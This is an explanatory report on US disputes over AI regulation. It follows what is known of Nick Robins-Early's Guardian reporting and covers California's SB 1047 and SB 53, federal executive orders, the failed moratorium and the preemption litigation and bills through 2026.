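# Nick Robins-Early's Guardian coverage of US fights over AI regulation

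## What is known of Robins-Early's reporting on AI law

Nick Robins-Early is a journalist in New York who writes for the Guardian. According to his profile there, he covers extremism, disinformation, technology and world news. Based on the available evidence, one of his bylined stories is about President Trump's attempt in December 2025 to stop US states from regulating artificial intelligence.

That attempt was part of a dispute already about two years old. Congress has never passed a general law on AI. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. In mid-2025 some members of Congress tried and failed to pass a "moratorium" barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Trump's December order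 sought much the same result without Congress. Much of the dispute has been over whether the states or the federal government should write the rules, and some of it over whether anyone should write them yet.

### The articles

Only one article on AI law can be linked to Robins-Early, the Guardian's report of 11 December 2025 on Trump's order. Websites that repost other publishers' stories credit it jointly to Robins-Early and Dara Kerr. The credit is probably right, because such sites normally copy the original byline, but it is unconfirmed. They sometimes drop or garble a name, and no independent work found so far cites the article and names its authors.

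Listings of the same kind credit the Guardian's report of the SB 1047 veto to Blake Montgomery, Johana Bhuiyan "and agencies". Agencies are news services, such as Reuters and the Associated Press, whose copy newspapers buy and use in their own stories. This byline is also unconfirmed, but if it is right, Robins-Early did not write the piece. Nothing else suggests that he did, and covering technology for the same newspaper is not enough reason to credit him with it.

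Research for this report found no article by Robins-Early on the rest of the dispute, including SB 1047 itself, Biden's order, the order's repeal and the moratorium. He may well have written about some of these. The report's author did not consult the Guardian's articles and made only a short search for works citing them, which barely covered law reviews and left out policy reports and interviews. The lack of results is therefore only weak evidence that he did not cover these subjects.

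The one independent page that names him comes from Bridgehead Communications, a public relations firm. Its Vital Signs service scans British health and social care coverage and keeps a page on each reporter it finds. Robins-Early's page repeats the description from his Guardian profile and counts two articles, dated 27 October 2025 and 26 August 2026. The count covers only the topics the service tracks. Software reads the bylines, and the firm warns that the result is not a complete record.

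This helps a little, because the two dates fall on either side of 11 December 2025 and show that Robins-Early was publishing in the Guardian before and after the order. That fits the byline in the listings, but it would fit equally well if somebody else had written the story. The count of two also doesn't show how much he writes, since the scan was of health coverage and would have no reason to include a story about a presidential order on state AI laws.

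Other Guardian reporters also cover AI regulation. Dan Milmo, for instance, wrote the paper's early November 2023 story about technology companies agreeing to let governments vet their AI tools. The Guardian's coverage of AI law is therefore much larger than Robins-Early's, and claims about the paper's coverage do not necessarily apply to his.

### State law, federal law and presidential orders

Readers need to know some American constitutional law to understand a news story about the December 2025 order, because the story depends on what a president can do to state laws.

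In the United States, Congress passes federal laws, which apply nationwide. Each of the 50 states also has its own legislature and governor, and can regulate nearly anything within its borders, including new technology, unless the Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it. A company that does business in a state generally has to follow that state's rules wherever it is headquartered, so a law passed in a state as large as California can change what the company does across the country.

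States make much of the binding US law on AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the law and economics of the field, describes federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary" and adds that "the binding rules are sectoral and state". Sectoral rules apply to a particular industry, whether or not a product contains AI. In the survey's example, a company called TechMed sells a product called MedScan AI to an American hospital network. At the federal level, the product is governed by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. States add their own rules. A 2024 Utah act, for example, requires people in regulated occupations to disclose their use of generative AI. The survey's summary is slightly oversimplified, because Congress did pass one binding law in 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images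 without consent, including images made with AI. But that law is narrow and doesn't address most questions about AI.

A state bill becomes law in roughly the way a federal one does. Both chambers of the legislature pass it, and the governor can then sign or veto it. California's legislature can override a veto if two thirds of the members of each chamber vote to do so, but this last happened more than forty years ago. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and the legislature did not override him, so the bill never became law and no company had to comply with it. A governor can veto only their own state's bills, and a president cannot veto state bills at all.

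An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies, and it is weaker than a statute. A president can use one to tell the Justice Department which lawsuits to prioritise, or to tell an agency to rewrite its guidance, but only under powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. Repealing a statute takes another statute, passed by majorities in both chambers of Congress, but a new president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, as happened to Biden's AI order after fifteen months.

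Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The doctrine comes from Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Sometimes Congress preempts state law openly, with a clause in a statute that forbids states to regulate some matter. In other cases a court finds that Congress did so by implication, which can be because nobody could obey both laws (a federal statute forbids a label that a state requires, say), because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or because Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room. A federal agency's regulations can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the authority to make them.

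In every one of these cases, the power to displace state law comes from the Constitution or from something Congress enacted. A president's wish that state laws should yield is not enough. LawAI, a legal research institute, applied this point to the December 2025 order. It explained that an executive order can announce policy goals and direct officials, and so this one "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". The order instead instructs officials to take steps that would make preemption easier later, or would make it harder for states to pass and enforce AI laws that the White House dislikes.

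The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and attached conditions to certain federal funds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that state AI laws survive because the federal government has not preempted them and Congress has refused to, and that the order tests this position through litigation and funding instead of statute. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) calls the push's success "far from certain" and predicts that the administration's likely legal theories will meet significant obstacles in court. To rule against a state, a judge would have to find that it broke an existing federal law or constitutional rule, and there is not much federal law on AI.

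### What a byline can show

If the listings are right, Robins-Early and Kerr covered the signing of the order together, in a story dated the day Trump signed it. The listings don't show how the two divided the reporting and writing, how the story described the order, whom it quoted, or which side's case it presented first.

Filling in those blanks from the event itself would be risky, because outlets may not have reported the signing in the same way. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), published the same day, opens with Trump signing an order "to override state AI laws". LawAI's lawyers explain that an executive order cannot do that, taken literally, and their commentary complains that "some headlines" gave this impression. Further down, Axios describes the mechanism more exactly, saying the order aims to gut state laws through legal challenges and by making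 federal grants depend on compliance. Readers would get a fairly good idea of the law from the whole article, but a wrong one from its first sentence alone.

The Guardian's story could have taken either course, or both, as Axios did. Even its headline would not establish which, since editors write the headlines at most newspapers.

Only the text of Robins-Early's coverage could show how he describes the order. The order's official title is "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", and LawAI advises readers in its commentary not to take that title at face value. A reporter can repeat the title, paraphrase it or set it beside a critic's description, and each choice gives the reader a somewhat different picture of the order.

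A news story that gives the Trump administration's case at length is poor evidence that its author finds the case convincing, because reporters often quote people they disagree with. The administration has justified its push partly by complaining of a "patchwork", the opponents' word for AI rules that differ from state to state. If a reporter writes that the White House considers the patchwork harmful, that statement is true if officials hold that view, whether or not the patchwork does any harm. The same goes for a report that a senator called the order an attack on the states.

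Not everything in a news story is attributed in this way. Axios wrote in its own voice that Trump and his AI adviser David Sacks were "moving aggressively in favor of industry". This is the outlet's own judgement, and a reader could fairly hold the outlet responsible for it. The same report says that populists in Trump's own movement pitched two alternative drafts to the White House that week and failed, a factual claim that other reporting could support or contradict. A reader needs the text of a story to sort its sentences into these kinds, and for Robins-Early's story a listing gives only names and a date.

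Robins-Early's own views on SB 1047, Biden's order and preemption are unknown, as there is no known interview or opinion piece in which he takes a position on any of them. According to his profile, he covers extremism and disinformation, but this doesn't show that he favours stricter rules for technology companies, because reporters with all sorts of opinions accept the same assignment.

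## California's SB 1047 in the official record

SB 1047, important background to the dispute over state AI laws, would have regulated frontier models in California, meaning the most capable AI models of their time. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and it then lacked only the governor's signature. The provisions below are from the final text.

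### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A newly trained model counted as one only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Salaries and other expenses did not count towards the $100 million.

The bill had separate thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on additional data. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a separate covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then took on a developer's duties.

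If a company spends $120 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the bill covers the model because both figures exceed its thresholds. If another company then spends $12 million fine-tuning that model at the same price per operation, it can buy 2 × 10^25 operations. The new version is not a covered model because, although it cost more than $10 million, it used fewer than the required 3 × 10^25 operations. To reach that threshold, the second company would have to spend $18 million or find computing a third cheaper.

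The bill still applies in part to the $12 million version, which is a "covered model derivative". The company that trained the original must take reasonable care that derivatives do not cause catastrophic harm, so it could be responsible for a modification that somebody else made.

The bill doesn't cover a start-up's $5 million model, which costs far less than $100 million and, at the same price per operation, uses less than a tenth of 10^26 operations. The model still wouldn't be covered if the start-up had made it by fine-tuning the large one, because $5 million is also below the fine-tuning threshold.

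### Critical harm

The developer's duties concerned only what the bill called "critical harm", which a covered model or a derivative had to cause or "materially enable". There were four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
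- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

This definition did not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or lost jobs. It also did not cover harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. For instance, if a model repeated weapons instructions already available in public libraries, the developer could argue that any resulting harm did not count.

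### What a developer had to do

Most of the bill's requirements applied before training began. The developer had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and what protections it would use, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. A senior employee had to be responsible for compliance. The developer also had to publish a copy of the protocol, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and the state's attorney general could ask for the full version.

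Also before training, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model *under its control*. That qualification matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer would not have had to shut down those copies, and usually couldn't have.

The bill required the developer, before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill did not require a state official to approve a release in advance, so the developer would have made the judgement itself and could later have had to defend it in court.

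The company had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first release and then every year. From January 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. It had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), within 72 hours.

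The attorney general could sue over violations. The largest fines applied when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $12 million and $36 million for the $120 million model. A court could also award damages or order the company to stop.

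The bill forbade developers to stop employees from reporting dangers to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, or to punish them for doing so. This protection also covered contractors and some unpaid advisers. It applied even if the employer had broken no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

CalCompute, the bill's other main proposal, was a public cloud computing cluster meant to give researchers and smaller companies access to computing power. The bill would only have set up a 14-member group to plan the cluster, and only if the legislature provided the money.

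### The August amendments and the votes

Earlier, stricter versions of the bill would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, created a state office called the Frontier Model Division, and made lying in certain compliance documents punishable as perjury. In August 2024, after heavy lobbying, the Assembly changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and removed the division and the perjury penalty.

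The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably mattered most. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in American negligence law, under which a court asks whether the defendant took the precautions a sensible person would have taken. "Reasonable assurance" is less familiar there and sounds more like a promise about the outcome. Under the final bill, courts would consider, among other things, how a company's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company could still be liable after a disaster, but the disaster alone would not prove that it had broken the law.

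SB 1047 still provided for state oversight after the Frontier Model Division was removed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that spring, listed a state entity to oversee model development among the bill's main features. The final bill replaced the division with a smaller body, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve regulations written by another agency.

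The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30–9 the next day.

Some news reports, including Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, give the Assembly vote as 41–9. CalMatters' transcript of the session confirms that this was the count announced in the chamber, and a bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly. But members can add their votes after the announcement. A bill on hydrogen fuelling stations, for example, was announced that day as passing 43–2 but appears in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) as 59–3. The same thing almost certainly happened with SB 1047. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists 48 votes in favour, and Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation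 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the full result as 48–16.

Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in each house, which is 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough support in the Senate, but its Assembly vote was six short of that threshold.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

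The text of the bill partly supports Newsom. The $5 million model in the example above would have been exempt however dangerous it was. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the thresholds for computing operations every year, partly providing the adaptability he wanted. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million figure, so dangerous models that cost less than that to train would have stayed exempt until the legislature amended the bill.

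He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In his view, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is weaker. The duties did cover the whole model, even one that mostly drafted emails, but they were meant to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, and a model that can help design a weapon can do so even if its developer sells it for office work.

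Finally, he objected that the bill was not based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute and California's own agencies as the kind of analysis that should come first.

Newsom rejected SB 1047 but promised to work with the legislature on another bill. He wrote that a California-only approach to regulating AI "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

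### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener also wrote, exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the law makes major AI companies disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
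| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for a narrower group of employees |
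| Plan for CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the state does not set a level of risk at which the company must withhold a model. For the $120 million model, the maximum fine for a first violation falls from $12 million under SB 1047 to $1 million.

The new law also kept the feature that Newsom had criticised most. It still identifies frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, so, like SB 1047, it misses small but dangerous models. However, it burdens the companies it covers much less. SB 53 does respond to his complaint about adaptability. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Both companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office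 of Emergency Services.

### The auditing laws of 2026

In its July 2026 analysis, *SB 813*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as SB 1047 would have done. Lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill. The committee found that California had still not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, despite several attempts. It thought the main obstacle was practical, since nobody had settled who was qualified to audit an AI company or what standards auditors should use.

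Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that begin to settle this. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to create, by January 2028, a process for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fees don't depend on the result.

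SB 813 explicitly states that no company has to hire an auditor, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. A company that passes an audit can cite it if someone sues over harm from its AI, but the audit does not decide the case. An early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given companies more protection by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards. Neither provision is in the final bill, which the Senate approved 37–0 after passing an earlier version 31–7.

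The companion law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that AI companies use to comply with state law. Auditors may not audit a company if a financial interest in it would compromise their independence, or negotiate for a job there during the audit. Those who break the rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general.

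Neither law requires the yearly audit that was in SB 1047. In 2026 the Illinois legislature went further and passed SB 315, which largely copies SB 53 but makes large developers pay for an independent audit every year. When the California committee wrote its analysis in July, the Illinois governor had signalled that he would sign the bill.

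## Federal orders and the attempts to override state laws

### Biden's order and its repeal

SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations had already appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required any company training a model above that threshold to report to the Commerce Department on the training, who held the model's weights, how the company was protecting them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

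Unlike SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release dangerous models, Biden's order contained no such ban. It also had a narrow legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect certain information from industry for national defence. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, notes that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to base reporting rules on that power. The bureau proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

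The order mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, had to write guidelines for testing AI models. Large agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, and the White House budget office had to write rules for the government's use of AI. Those rules, issued in March 2024, required agencies to assess the risks before using AI in ways that could affect people's safety or rights.

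Within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, Trump signed Order 14148, which revoked Biden's AI order and dozens of his other orders. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which made American "dominance" in AI the government's policy and asked officials for a plan to achieve it, which they published that July. Order 14179 put no duties on AI developers.

Cancelling an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have already done under it, so Order 14179 also directed officials to review that work and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The reporting scheme for developers ended because no final rule kept it in force. NIST's guidance stayed available for companies to use because it was voluntary. The AI Safety Institute, whose work Newsom had cited when he vetoed SB 1047, also remained, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards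 and Innovation in June 2025.

The budget office replaced Biden's rules for government AI in April 2025, but it kept the chief AI officers and still required testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. Ropes & Gray therefore go a little too far in describing the January 2025 change as a rollback of the minimum safeguards for high-risk AI in government.

### The moratorium

After the repeal, most new rules for AI came from the states. According to Ropes & Gray, all 50 introduced AI bills in 2025 and 38 adopted at least one. House Republicans tried to stop this with a provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, with some exceptions, such as laws that treat AI like any other technology. The provision set no federal rules to replace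 the state laws. The House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May 2025.

The Senate was considering the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. A ban on state laws has little to do with the budget, so Senate Republicans tied it to federal money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for internet connections that Congress created in 2021. In the final drafts, as Bullock explains, the moratorium put BEAD money at risk only in states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding. States that turned down the new money could have kept regulating AI.

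Bullock quotes two commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who said that California and New York could afford to refuse the broadband money, while small conservative states with large rural populations needed it. If they were right, the moratorium would have had the least effect on the two states whose AI safety laws most worried its supporters.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The moratorium had more support than the margin suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main advocate, but then withdrew her support. After that deal collapsed, Cruz and other senators who had wanted the moratorium also voted to remove it.

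Supporters tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. A draft executive order aimed at state AI laws leaked the same day. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, and Trump signed a final version of the order on 11 December. The Guardian article credited to Robins-Early and Kerr covers the signing.

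### What Order 14365 told officials to do

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Order 14365, assigns most of its tasks to four parts of the federal government. The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The task force can sue on several grounds, including that a law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is unlawful for any other reason in the attorney general's judgment.

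The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a review naming "onerous" state laws. The review had to include at least the laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. California's SB 53 requires disclosures, so it could fall into the second group if a court accepted the argument that those requirements are unconstitutional.

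Two other parts of the order depend on this review. States with laws on the list were to lose their "non-deployment" BEAD funds, which are for purposes other than building broadband networks, as far as federal law allows. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC therefore has no deadline until Commerce publishes the list. Commerce missed its own deadline, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), a summary for the law firm's May newsletter, noted that the review had still not appeared.

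Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to the grants they control. A state that already had an offending law might keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

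Finally, two White House advisers had to draft legislation for Congress. Their proposal could not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data-centre matters, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so they do not stop the task force from suing a state over a child-safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list.

### Why lawyers doubted the plan

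The order could not displace any state law by itself, so the administration needed judges to rule that particular state laws already broke federal law, or states to back down for financial reasons. In the meantime, companies had to keep complying. Ropes & Gray stresses that a state AI law remains binding until a court invalidates it.

The argument about interstate commerce rests on a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly restrict it even when Congress has passed no law. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. Laws that favour local companies over outsiders are most at risk, and most state AI laws don't do that. SB 53, for instance, applies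 to a large developer whether it is based in San Francisco or Seattle.

Supporters of preemption prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), about an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI safety laws fail this test because they probably won't make anyone much safer. Bullock, writing about the leaked draft, replies that this is a policy judgement, which courts usually leave to legislatures. He calls the commerce argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws named in the draft. He is probably right about the outcome, but *Ross* did not abolish the *Pike* test, so a judge who doubted a safety law's benefits could still rely on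 it.

The shortage of federal AI rules weakens the argument that existing federal regulations override state laws. The order sets out what must happen "until such a national standard exists". Ropes & Gray think this admission could even lead judges to question whether the federal government has standing, meaning a concrete enough interest of its own to bring a case. The FCC has authority over communications services, which do not include AI systems under existing precedents. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who nonetheless called the attempt to use communications law this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

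The FTC's part of the plan depends on a 1914 law against unfair and deceptive business practices. States have long enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it, often in cooperation with the FTC, and courts have not traditionally read the 1914 law as overriding state law. A state could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great political or economic importance.

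Bullock thought the funding conditions were the part most likely to change what states do. The non-deployment money came to an estimated $21 billion or more, about half of the BEAD program. Federal agencies also give state and local governments more than $250 billion a year in discretionary grants. Even if the administration lost in court, it could get some of what it wanted, because a state legislature facing years of delayed funding might drop a bill rather than wait for a ruling.

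The states would have a reasonable case, though. In 2025 the Department of Transportation required states to help enforce federal immigration law as a condition of transport grants. That November, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant laws, acted arbitrarily, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. States could make all three arguments about broadband money and AI. Bullock declined to predict the result because the grant programs differ and higher courts had not yet reviewed the Rhode Island ruling.

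### Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI Corp v Weiser*, but brought no case for several months. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state AI law that Trump's order singles out. The law covered AI systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

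The Justice Department (2026) asked to join xAI's side on 24 April. Whitford (2026), in *US DOJ targets Colorado after Trump urges state AI law crackdown*, called this the department's first concrete step after the order. In its announcement, the department argued that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits discrimination by states. In its view, the law pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex to avoid unequal results, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not rely on preemption or interstate commerce in the announcement.

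This argument avoids the weaknesses of the other theories because it needs no federal AI law, but it applies to fewer state laws. A judge who accepted it might strike down other states' rules on algorithmic discrimination. The argument would be of little use against a safety disclosure law such as SB 53, which doesn't concern race or sex.

No court ruled on the argument. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, reported that Colorado had agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the company's request for an injunction was pending. Then, on 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people when AI is used. According to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), the new law drops mandatory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027.

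The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but the lawsuit may not have been the main reason. Polis, the Democratic governor, had criticised the original law since signing it, and Bullock noted in 2025 that he had even supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a state that wanted to keep its law would respond.

On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the proposal.

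Minnesota defended its ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of a person's intimate parts from a picture that doesn't show them. The law set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the law restricted free speech. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department filed in support of the company.

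On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, so Minnesota could keep enforcing it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a lawyer's record of the case, he refused mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing. He also found no irreparable harm to the company, and Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. He did not consider whether the ban violates the First Amendment, which left that question open for other states. xAI appealed the same day.

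### The return to Congress

The White House published its request for legislation on 20 March 2026. Like the December order, the request called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. Under this division, a state could have banned employers from using a biased hiring program but could not have told the developer how to train the model behind it.

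The draft also differed from the 2025 moratorium by supplying federal rules to replace the state ones. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost developers up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the new standards, but in practice this meant preempting the state laws. The draft would also have displaced AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

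Trump had moved slightly closer to Biden's approach a few days earlier. In an order signed at the start of June, he set up federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call reported that the reviews were voluntary, whereas Biden had made reporting compulsory.

Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among the five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as drawn from the June draft. The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the Illinois audit bill. It would not affect general laws that happen to apply to AI, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, or state purchasing.

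Congress had not passed any of this by the autumn. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay that month's recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In October a draft bill by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, leaked to the press. It would also override some state laws.

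The November elections changed the prospects for preemption because Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were rewriting it to protect stronger state rules. In a summary dated 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal standard would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

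A federal floor would give companies less uniformity than the June draft, since Illinois, for example, could keep an audit requirement stricter than the federal one. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws is more protective, which is sometimes hard. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but from fewer companies. If Congress doesn't specify how to compare such laws, the courts will have to decide.

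## What industry, safety advocates and lawmakers argued

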